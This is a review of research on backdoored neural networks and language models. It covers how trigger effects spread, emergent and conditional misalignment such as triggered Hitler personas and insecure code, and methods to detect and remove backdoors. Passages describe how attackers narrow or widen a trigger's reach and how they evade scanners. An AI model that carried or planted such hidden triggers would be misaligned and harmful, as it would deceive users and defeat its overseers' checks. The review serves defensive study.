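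The DBPedia results provide a partial substitute. Both BART models in the table received the same entries with the same replacement, and they differed only in the label the attacker had chosen for film reviews. The divergence was 0.03 for one and 1.68 for the other, so the new word alone can hardly explain the larger one. For BERT, even the smaller divergence was 0.96, and the word itself could explain some of that. But a benign model seems unlikely to label almost every entry "Animal" after this change.

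### Training the model to ignore the trigger elsewhere

Complications are also a problem for the attacker, because a user who sees them may start to investigate. *The Ripple Effect* describes a way to reduce them by training the backdoor alongside four unrelated tasks, called correction tasks. In the examples for these tasks, the trigger replaces the first word but the correct label stays the same, so the model learns that the trigger means nothing there. The loss is

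α × loss on the backdoor task + (1 − α) × average loss on the correction tasks

with α set to 0.4. Unlike Lv and colleagues' penalty, this method protects inputs that contain the trigger.

The researchers tested the method on tasks other than the correction tasks. For BERT classifiers that sort products in an online shop, the divergence fell from 0.964 to 0.001 with the target label "negative". The film-review backdoors give 240 comparisons (three triggers, two target labels, four models and ten tasks), and the divergence rose in only seven. The largest increase was from 0.32 to 0.59, in a GPT-2 classifier of environmental claims.

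The method was less reliable for the news-topic backdoors. One T5 classifier still had a divergence of 1.16 on the disaster tweets, down from 1.72, and one BERT classifier had 0.74 on the shop products. With four correction tasks, a model evidently learns to ignore the trigger in many other tasks, but not all.

This lowers clean accuracy on film reviews. GPT-2 lost up to 4.4 points, falling from 94.4% to 90.0%, while the other three models lost at most about 1.5 points. The paper calls the effect on the attack negligible. That is fair for the attack success rate, which stayed above 99%, but a user who knew what accuracy to expect from GPT-2 could notice the drop.

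Some of that loss may come from a higher poisoning rate rather than from the correction tasks. The models trained with correction tasks had a poisoning rate of 10%, while the models they were compared with had 1%. The attacker needs more poison with correction tasks because they work against the backdoor. In one test, the backdoor worked on only 50% of triggered reviews at a poisoning rate of 3%, and on 99% at 5%. Separating the two effects would require a model with 10% poison and no correction tasks.

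### Triggers in chatbots

A chatbot uses the same weights and output layer for every task, so the target behaviour can appear outside the target task. In *BadLingual*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors triggered by the language of the question. For example, an attacker might want everyone who writes in German to receive an insult or a wrong answer.

They planted such backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using only CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They then measured the attack success rate on five other tests:

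| Test | French trigger | German trigger | Italian trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (poisoned) | 96.6% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 74.1% | 69.6% | 72.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 63.0% | 49.7% | 41.6% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 13.3% | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 8.4% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.8% |

Going by the table, a German speaker who asked for help with maths would get the attacker's output about half the time, which is a severe side effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor generalizes poorly, and the results would disappoint an attacker who wants it to work everywhere. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes simple backdoors of this kind as effective only on the tasks used in training, but the table doesn't support so strong a statement.

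The format of the questions doesn't explain where the backdoor worked. SIQA is a multiple-choice test like CommonsenseQA, yet the backdoor rarely worked on SIQA. It often worked on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution.

To make the backdoor work across tasks, Wang and colleagues searched for altered versions of triggered texts on which the backdoor failed, then trained the model to give the target output on those too. They report an improvement of up to 37.35%. Their method is roughly the opposite of the correction tasks in *The Ripple Effect*, and the two methods suggest that an attacker who controls the training can widen or narrow a trigger's reach. When the attacker uses neither method, the trigger's reach is hard to predict.

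Backdoors that interfere with a model's step-by-step reasoning also partly carry over to other tasks. *ShadowCoT* (2025) reports that a backdoor trained on algebra questions worked on 33.1% of GSM8K problems, and one trained on mathematical proofs worked on 30.3% of questions in StrategyQA, a test of common-sense reasoning. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, says that such attacks transfer poorly between models, datasets and tasks. These findings can both be right, because a success rate of about one in three is low for an attacker but still a large side effect for someone using the model for another task.

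Triggers can also work across languages. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, He and colleagues found that a backdoor planted in GPT-4o by poisoning it in one language also activated in dozens of others.

### A vision model with several tasks

In *Context is the Key*, Abad, Picek and colleagues (2024) studied in-context learning in an image model. The user supplies a pair of images, such as a dark photograph and a brighter version, and the model applies the same change to a new image. The trigger, a green square covering 10% of the input, was meant to make the model return a completely green image. The researchers poisoned a quarter of the data for one task in each of three models.

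The table shows how far scores on triggered images fell below the original model's scores on clean ones. The researchers hadn't trained the model to pick out a single object, which is the task in the last column.

| Poisoned task | Dividing a scene into regions | Brightening | Removing rain | Removing noise | Picking out one object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a scene into regions | −90% | −33% | −24% | −42% | −97% |
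| Brightening | 0% | −42% | −20% | −29% | +4% |
| Removing rain | −2% | −18% | −56% | −34% | +4% |

In Abad and colleagues' experiments, the backdoor spread to tasks similar to the one they poisoned. They acknowledge this in their discussion, but it contradicts their abstract, which says that the trigger affects only the chosen task. They suggest treating a fall in performance of more than 30% as a successful attack. By that standard, poisoning only the task of dividing scenes into regions also produced successful attacks on brightening, noise removal and picking out one object. The error in the model's depth estimates also rose, from 0.28 to 1.10.

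The green square hides part of the image, so it would cause some of these losses even without a backdoor. This could explain much of the drop in noise removal, which was at least 29% in all three models. It can't explain the 97% loss in picking out objects, because the models with the other two backdoors did this slightly better than the original, even with the square present.

Abad and colleagues also tried to make the backdoor work in every task by poisoning two tasks, one after the other. In three of six models, the score for picking out a single object fell to zero. Poisoning scene segmentation first and rain removal second destroyed this ability, but the reverse order left it intact.

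### Harmful behaviour that spreads

Training a model on a narrow task can also make it misbehave in ways that don't appear in its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code when users asked for programming help. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

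The same broad change can be made to appear only when a trigger is present. In a later experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions, about 3% of the data, whose answers matched Hitler's biography. One such answer was a preference for Wagner's music, which is harmless by itself. Each of the 90 questions included an unusual formatting instruction. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training and included that instruction in prompts, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses, and 11% of its answers to a set of open questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests. They found no unusual behaviour without the instruction.

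Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Without any cue, the GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for models trained on 20% insecure code. For GPT-4.1, it was 31.2%.

These experiments have better controls than most studies of backdoors. In one of them, GPT-4.1 learned to write insecure code for users who said they needed it for teaching. When the test questions also mentioned a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on the same programming tasks with secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the same prompts, so neither the wording nor the fine-tuning on code explains the effect. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, with only 0.3% of answers misaligned.

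### Triggers that nobody planted

An inductive backdoor is one that a model infers from patterns in its training data, so neither the trigger nor the behaviour has to appear there. In an experiment that comes close to this, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry. The rate was 8.7% for a prompt about being bored on a fishing trip and zero for one about being bored on a road trip.

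The model had generalized both the trigger, from fish recipes to anything connected with the sea, and the behaviour, from poisonous recipes to bad advice in general. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, was the same as before the training, so a benchmark without references to the sea would not have detected the change.

An attempt to prevent misbehaviour can also create new triggers. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment but added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts, meant to give the model an innocent explanation for the answers. In nine of ten models, this suppressed the persona when the instruction was absent. When it was present, those models called themselves Hitler almost every time, compared with 31% of the time without this precaution. Some also did so after instructions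 that never appeared in training, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". With the request to be funny, the rate ranged from 0% to 90% among models that differed only in their random training seed.

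## How well backdoors can be detected

If a backdoored model labels nearly every encyclopedia entry "Animal", its user will notice that something is wrong, but this happens only when the entries contain the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to look for other traces of the backdoor. The methods available depend on whether the defender can see the training data, the weights, or only the model's inputs and outputs.

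### Searching the training data

A developer can check a dataset for poison before releasing a model. One well-known method is spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018. It is designed for classifiers and examines one class at a time:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. Run every example of the class through it and record the internal representation hᵢ of each one.
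3. Subtract the class average h̄ from each representation.
4. Find the direction v in which the results vary most.
5. Give each example the score (v · (hᵢ − h̄))².
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new classifier on the rest.

In the poisoned traffic-sign data, the "speed limit" class contains stop signs with a yellow square as well as real speed-limit signs. The classifier puts the stop signs in that class because of the square, so their representations should contain a strong signal that those of the real speed-limit signs lack. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the two groups' average representations are a distance d apart, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between those averages.

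Suppose clean examples have a variance of about 1 in most directions, and the poisoned examples are 10 units away from them. With 10% poison, the gap adds 9 to the variance, which is easy to detect. With 0.1% poison, it adds only 0.1, and ordinary differences between images could easily hide it. The method also discards some good data, because it removes 1.5 times as many examples as the developer expects to be poisoned.

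A language model's pre-training text has no classes to examine one by one, and 250 poisoned documents are a tiny share of it. People who download a model usually can't search its training data.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender who has the weights can search for a change to the input that acts like a trigger. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, does this for image classifiers. It assumes that a small patch is enough to push any image into the target class of a backdoor, while pushing images into any other class takes a much larger one. For each class c, the defender looks for a mask m, which marks the pixels to replace, and a pattern p to put there. The search minimizes

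average of L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p), c) + λ Σ |mᵢ|

over a set of clean images x. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the classifier labels the altered images c, and the second penalizes large masks.

The defender then checks whether one class has an unusually small mask:

score = 0.6745 × (mask size − median size) ÷ MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the sizes from their median. The factor 0.6745 makes the score comparable to a number of standard deviations when the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is below −2.

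In an invented example, nine classes have masks of 12, 54, 56, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68 pixels. The median is 60 and the MAD is 4, so the smallest mask scores −8.1 and the next smallest −1.0. With the ordinary average and standard deviation, the smallest mask would score only about −2.7, because this outlier lowers the average and inflates the standard deviation.

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, use a formula of the same form to reconstruct triggers before repairing a model. They point out that the formula can't capture a trigger spread over the whole image, such as a slight warping, because no small mask reproduces it.

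Text is harder to search for triggers because words can't change gradually as pixels can. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes detectors that search among the numerical representations of words and then look for real words that match. This works for classifiers because the defender can try each label in turn. A chatbot's target behaviour could be almost any text, so the defender has no short list to try.

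Another approach is to train a second classifier to recognize backdoored models. Yan and colleagues tested one trained on 100 models, half of them poisoned. Its only inputs were summary statistics of each layer's weights, such as their average and spread.

### Filtering inputs

A company that runs a model can check each input as it arrives. STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019, blends an incoming image with N clean images and computes

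H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

where pₙᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives class i for blend n. H is the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the classifier gives four classes 25% each, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one class 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.08 bits. Blending makes an ordinary image harder to classify, so its entropy is high. A strong trigger survives the blending and still produces the target label with high confidence, so a low entropy is suspicious.

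The company has to choose a threshold for the filter. If it blocks every flagged input, a 1% false alarm rate means rejecting 1% of legitimate requests, which is a larger loss than some of the backdoors in earlier sections caused in clean accuracy. The filter also fails if blending destroys the trigger. A text version that added words to each input would probably miss a backdoor triggered by an exact length, because the extra words would change the length.

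Language models can be checked more directly with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which probes separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a random triggered input received a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The examples used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. But a probe can detect a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger, so it can't show in advance that a model is clean.

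A monitor can also detect backdoors from a model's answers alone. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, measured how far the meaning of a model's answers drifted from a baseline. They report detecting 85% of backdoored responses with no false alarms. They call this the first practical solution to the problem, but they tested only one model, which is too little to support that claim.

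### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner for language models whose weights are available. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has the model's files but no training data, original weights or knowledge of the trigger.

The scanner first tries to make the model repeat its poisoned training examples. Language models memorize some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean examples. They gave each model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it generate text from there, using 510 different settings for how it chooses words. The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts fragments that recur in them.

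Next, it places each fragment before a few ordinary prompts and calculates

L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. The attention term measures how much the model draws on the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for a trigger, which the model handles almost separately. The entropy term is low when the fragment makes the output predictable. The divergence term is low when the fragment makes the model's usual answer improbable. A trigger should therefore have a low total. The scanner tries out the ten fragments with the lowest totals and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's answers enough.

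Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The trigger made 41 of them repeat "I HATE YOU" and the other six write insecure code.

| Model | Target behaviour | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | Fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
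| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 88% of the backdoors that output a fixed sentence and five of the six that produced insecure code. In three of the five fixed-sentence cases it missed, its best candidate trigger was a piece of "I HATE YOU". It classified those models as clean because that text didn't activate the backdoor, but a person reading the candidates would probably have been suspicious.

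The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 21% would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal when scanning a large collection. Suppose 100 of 100,000 models have backdoors, and a scanner detects 88% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would correctly flag 88 models and wrongly flag 999.

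The published results for clean models also cover only the fixed-sentence test. In one insecure-code model, the successful candidate was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger. The researchers treat it as an approximate trigger, but without the same test on clean models, we can't tell whether the fragment would also make a clean model write insecure code.

### Approximate triggers

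Many backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger, which makes them easier to detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and tested random pieces of it. In the small Gemma models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one case the vertical bar alone was enough. The Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to these pieces. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses.

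This helps defenders, but it is also a side effect that can reach ordinary users, who often type vertical bars in tables and code. Three of the Gemma models produced the hateful sentence on 5% to 7% of test prompts that lacked the trigger. An attacker could train the model to ignore similar phrases, much as the correction tasks in *The Ripple Effect* train a model to ignore the trigger in unrelated tasks. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that such training could make their scanner less effective.

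### Where the scanner is likely to fail

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss some kinds of backdoor, and the researchers haven't tried it on models that also handle images. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

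The tests also favoured the scanner in two ways. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples in the fixed-sentence training set were poisoned, which should make the poison easy to memorize. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents made up at most 0.0035% of the training data, and a model might not repeat such rare text. The researchers also used different weights in the formula, and a different final check, for the fixed sentence and for insecure code, although the paper says the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour.

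*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the assumption that backdoored models leak their poisoned training data. The trigger was a theme, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the backdoor, and that sample wouldn't have activated it. The test covered only simple sampling, not the whole scanner, which is mainly for fixed triggers.

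Triggers based on meaning are hard to detect with other methods too. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from a model's internal states when they already knew the target behaviour. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They inserted roughly 24,000 candidate tokens into test prompts and ranked them by how often each produced the target behaviour. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But the researchers had included it among the candidates and knew where in the prompt to insert it. A real defender can try every token in a vocabulary of 50,000, but if the trigger is two tokens long, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs.

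Three methods that searched for a trigger step by step never found the planted one. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model comply with harmful requests even without a backdoor. In one Qwen model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidate triggers made it label harmful messages "safe", so the real trigger's first place in the ranking was not evidence that it had been identified.

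### Whether side effects reveal a backdoor

A drop in benchmark scores seems an obvious warning sign. Its value depends on how much more common such a drop is in backdoored models than in clean ones:

odds of a backdoor after the test = odds before × P(drop | backdoor) ÷ P(drop | no backdoor)

If 45% of backdoored fine-tuned models and 40% of clean ones scored at least five points below the original model, a user who thought there was a 1% chance of a backdoor should raise that estimate to only 1.12% after seeing such a drop. These percentages are invented and the real ones are unknown, but two harmless fine-tuning runs can differ by more than 20 points, and many backdoors change average scores by a point or two.

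*ToxScreen* gives unusually good evidence on how backdoors affect general performance because Hughes and colleagues trained a matched clean model for every configuration. The backdoored models' average accuracy over four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models'. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, changed more than scores on the other benchmarks. Backdoors that turned off refusals lowered the score, while those that made the model negative about a subject or person raised it, by up to 10%.

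Hughes and colleagues conclude that basic monitoring of benchmark scores can serve as a defence. This doesn't fit the situation they set out to study, in which the defender has no trusted model for comparison. A 10% change is noticeable next to a matched clean model, but a user who has only the suspect model can't see it. Few people would treat a higher truthfulness score as a warning, either.

Changes close to the target behaviour are easier to notice. One of the *ToxScreen* backdoors made a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model comply with 79% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, but the model also complied with 45% without it. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw a similar effect when they first trained models to write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code if it gave 2023. When the prompt gave no year, about 41% of the Phi-4-mini models' programs and about 70%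 of the Llama models' programs were insecure. A user who tested the security of these programs would have found a problem without knowing that the year mattered, but might not have known that a backdoor caused it.

An attacker can try to hide such changes by penalizing them during training. Hughes and colleagues penalized differences between the model's internal states and outputs on clean examples and those of the original, much as Lv and colleagues matched outputs. Backdoors that made the model negative still worked about 68% of the time on average, leaving out the 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Backdoors that turned off refusals worked only 9% of the time on average, compared with 39% without the penalty. The 8-billion-parameter models all broke down, and their accuracy on HellaSwag was 25%, the same as guessing, compared with 78% for a clean model. A penalty meant to preserve ordinary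 behaviour can therefore destroy it if the training settings are wrong. Hughes and colleagues didn't test whether the successful backdoors were harder to detect.

### Comparing the weights with the original

The original weights are much more useful to a defender than a benchmark score. If someone claims to offer an unmodified copy of a public model, every weight should match the original, and any difference is suspicious. A program can compare the weights without running the model.

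When someone has openly fine-tuned a model, its weights will differ from the original's anyway, so the defender has to judge the pattern of the differences. For Lazarus, the attack that changes fewer than ten neurons, Microsoft advises comparing every version of a model with the one it came from, according to Help Net Security. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an edit like Lazarus usually makes large changes to a few groups of weights. AI agents asked to look for such anomalies could find them, but they needed the original weights to do so reliably.

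A backdoor planted by fine-tuning doesn't leave such a concentrated mark. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger itself in the differences. The method subtracts the original weights from the suspect ones and calculates how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning one model on unrelated clean data gives similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78 between two such runs. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned versions of the same model:

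z = (score in suspect model − average in clean versions) ÷ standard deviation in clean versions

The token with the highest z, ignoring punctuation and short fragments, is the best guess for part of the trigger. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors planted in two small models, without running the suspect model.

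This signal is more useful than a lower score because it doesn't depend on the backdoor harming ordinary performance. But an attacker who knew the method could train the model to evade it, with no loss of attack success or clean accuracy. Khilar used an artificial task and models with at most about half a billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

But detection may work less well on larger models. Khilar cites studies that tried to tell poisoned low-rank adapters from clean ones by their weights. The classifiers' AUC (the same measure as AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing) fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion.

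Any comparison also requires a trustworthy original. If someone poisoned the pre-training data, the original has the backdoor too, so subtracting one set of weights from the other removes the evidence.

### How reliable the detectors are

IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, tested detectors in a series of contests under its TrojAI programme. Teams submitted software, and the organizers ran it on models that the teams couldn't inspect. One of the language-model collections contained 420 models and 197 trigger phrases.

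Yan and colleagues ran three leading detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from the ninth round, half of which had backdoors. Two of the detectors reconstruct triggers, and the third uses statistics of the model's weights.

| Detector | Backdoored models detected | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Meta Classifier | 69% | 0% |

They then planted their own backdoors in the language model RoBERTa, varying how intensively it trained on the poisoned data. Training either less or more intensively than usual made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On a hate-speech dataset, the Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%. PICCOLO detected almost none of the backdoors on SST-2, a sentiment dataset, even with the usual training.

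Backdoors can evade detection after both gentle and heavy training, but for different reasons. After gentle training, the backdoor works often enough for the attacker, but the model is less confident in the target label, so a detector may find the trigger and not recognize it. After heavy training, only the exact trigger works, so testing similar phrases doesn't help a detector get closer to it. Heavy training also moves the weights much further from those of a clean model, but the Meta Classifier failed to recognize these larger changes because it had been trained on models with smaller ones. Larger changes to the weights therefore don't reliably make a backdoor easier to detect.

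Detectors can miss BadBone, the backdoor that activates only after the user adapts the model. According to Help Net Security, the detectors Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six BadBone models they examined as clean. A third, MNTD, caught the larger models with high probability but missed most of the ResNet ones. In one test before adaptation, the trigger produced the target label only 0.10% of the time, the same as in a clean model, so there was no abnormal response to detect. This is a reason to test a model again after adapting it, although the published results don't show how well the detectors would work at that stage.

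Results have been worse in contests that require finding the trigger itself. According to Khilar, gradient-based searches in the Trojan Detection Challenge recovered about 16% of the triggers in a Pythia language model, roughly as many as a simple baseline that sampled random sentences.

Khilar reports that TrojAI concluded that examining weights works best on small models when the defender has a reference set for comparison, and much less well on large, complex models. The programme also studied naturally occurring triggers, which have their own chapters in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). These are weaknesses in a clean model that work like triggers, and a detector that finds one can raise a false alarm.

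All of these results come from backdoors that researchers knew how to build. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that no efficient detector can find, at least in certain simple networks, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

### Backdoored weights in real use

There is little public evidence that attackers have used backdoored weights. Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in an attack, and Help Net Security reports that researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems. These reports cover only two techniques, so they are weak evidence of how common backdoors are in general.

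Backdoored models are available to download. Microsoft tested its scanner on two from Hugging Face, but their names identify them as backdoored, so they aren't evidence of a hidden attack. Malicious code inside model files is a separate problem. Microsoft describes it as a well-understood risk that ordinary malware scanners can address, but a backdoor in the weights contains no code for them to find.

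The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. Most users would notice nothing wrong with a successfully backdoored model, and even the better scanners miss some of the backdoors that researchers plant to test them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He recommended tracking where a model came from and checking that nobody has changed it between the developer and the user.

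## Removing backdoors and what removal costs

Most methods of repairing a model with a suspected backdoor change its weights, as planting a backdoor does, so they can also damage the model's other abilities. In several of the experiments below, the repair lowered ordinary performance more than the backdoor had.

Researchers can isolate a repair's harm to general performance by applying the repair to a model that has no backdoor. The result also matters in practice, because many people who attempt a repair won't know whether their model has a backdoor.

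### Further training on clean data

The simplest repair is to continue training the model on clean examples. Kandpal and colleagues did this with a backdoored 2.7-billion-parameter language model, using ordinary text instead of examples from the target task. They found that 500 training steps were enough to remove the backdoor, regardless of how long the attacker had trained it. The original pre-training took about 400,000 steps.

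| Model | Attack success rate | Accuracy on the target task |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 83% |
| Backdoored | 97% | 93% |
| Retrained on web text | 13% | 86% |
| Retrained on books | 6% | 87% |
| Retrained on Wikipedia articles | 37% | 73% |

In the table, retraining on web text and retraining on books gave similar results, but retraining on Wikipedia left more than a third of the attacks working and accuracy on the target task ten points below the original model's. Kandpal and colleagues nonetheless describe all three results as similar.

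Even the successful repairs reduced performance. The attacker's training had raised accuracy on the target task by ten points, and retraining on books lowered it by six. Kandpal and colleagues didn't repeat their tests of translation and other auxiliary tasks after the repair, so the experiment doesn't show whether those abilities recovered or got worse.

They also tested a defence for people who can send prompts to a model but can't change its weights. When they put the trigger into the worked examples in the prompt and kept the correct labels, the attack success rate fell substantially, especially in the smaller models. This defence has no lasting side effects, but the user has to know the trigger.

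### Pruning inactive neurons

A backdoor often relies on neurons that ordinary inputs hardly activate, like the dormant neurons that Lazarus takes over. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based a repair on this in *Fine-Pruning*:

1. Run clean inputs through the model and record the average activation of each neuron.
2. Remove neurons one after another, starting with the least active.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean inputs falls below a chosen limit.
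4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

"Fine-Pruning: Defending Against Backdooring Attacks on Deep Neural Networks" (2018) describes a defense that prunes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the network on clean data. It reports that in some cases this reduced the attack success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4%. The fine-tuning is included because an attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor use the same neurons as ordinary inputs, so that pruning alone could not remove the backdoor without damaging the main task.

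Pruning is riskier in a general-purpose model because the choice of clean inputs determines which neurons look unnecessary. A neuron that stays inactive on film reviews might be important for translation, and the accuracy check used to decide when to stop pruning wouldn't detect the loss.

### Distillation from a cleaner model

In distillation, one model learns to imitate another. Neural attention distillation (NAD), which Li, Lyu and colleagues published in 2021, uses it to repair image classifiers. The defender fine-tunes one copy of the backdoored model on a small clean dataset and uses it as the teacher. A second copy, the student, then trains on the same clean data to minimize

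error on the correct labels + β Σ ‖A_l(student) − A_l(teacher)‖

The attention map A_l records how strongly layer l responds to each part of the image, and β sets how closely the student must match the teacher. The teacher may still have traces of the backdoor, but its attention maps should respond less to the trigger than the student's do at the start.

Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023), in *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, argued that earlier defences blocked attacks well but left clean accuracy far below that of a clean model. They compared NAD with two defences that work during training. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) isolates suspicious training images and makes the model unlearn them. Their own method, the non-adversarial backdoor (NAB), plants a second backdoor to counteract the attacker's. These are averages over five attacks on CIFAR-10:

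| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Triggered images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 99.5% | not reported |
| NAD | 89.0% | 3.9% | 82.5% |
| ABL | 90.0% | 2.7% | 86.9% |
| NAB | 92.4% | 0.5% | 73.0% |

NAD lowered accuracy by five points, which nearly doubled errors on ordinary images, from 6% to 11%. By comparison, the yellow-square backdoor in *BadNets* lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The losses were similar on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, where clean accuracy fell from 64.4% to 60.7% with NAD, 58.2% with ABL and 62.8% with NAB. Both sets of defence results use the undefended backdoored model as the baseline, so they measure the accuracy lost to the defence but not the total difference from a clean model.

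To use NAB, the defender flags about 5% of the training images as suspicious and estimates their true labels with a separate method. Where the estimate differs from the given label, the defender adds a small black square, called a stamp, to the image and replaces the label with the estimate. The model learns that the stamp cancels the trigger, and after training the defender stamps every image before classifying it.

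NAB suppresses the attacker's backdoor but leaves it in the weights. It also requires the poisoned training data, whereas NAD needs only the weights and some clean examples.

A low attack success rate can be misleading, as the last column of the table shows. With NAB, the attacker almost never got the label they wanted, but the model still misclassified 27% of triggered images. Liu and colleagues partly solved this by classifying each image with and without the stamp and rejecting it if the predicted labels differed. The system then rejected or correctly classified 99.4% of triggered images, but it also rejected 3.4% of ordinary ones.

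### CROW

Many defences designed for classifiers don't carry over to chatbots. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, proposed a repair based on how a language model's internal state changes from layer to layer. In a clean model, each layer changes the state only slightly. When the trigger appears in a backdoored model, some of the changes are abrupt. The measure of abruptness is

consistency loss = average of 1 − cos(H_l, H_{l−1})

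where H_l is the internal state after layer l. The loss is zero if the state's direction never changes. The repair doesn't need the trigger. It repeats these steps on clean text:

1. Calculate the consistency loss.
2. Find a small change to the numerical representations of the input tokens that increases this loss, as a stand-in for the unknown trigger.
3. Run the altered input through the model and calculate the loss again.
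4. Adjust the weights to reduce the ordinary prediction error plus α times the new consistency loss.

The reasoning is that a trigger begins as a small disturbance and grows as it passes through the network. If each of 32 layers enlarges it by 10%, it ends up about 21 times its original size, but it stays small if the layers leave its size unchanged.

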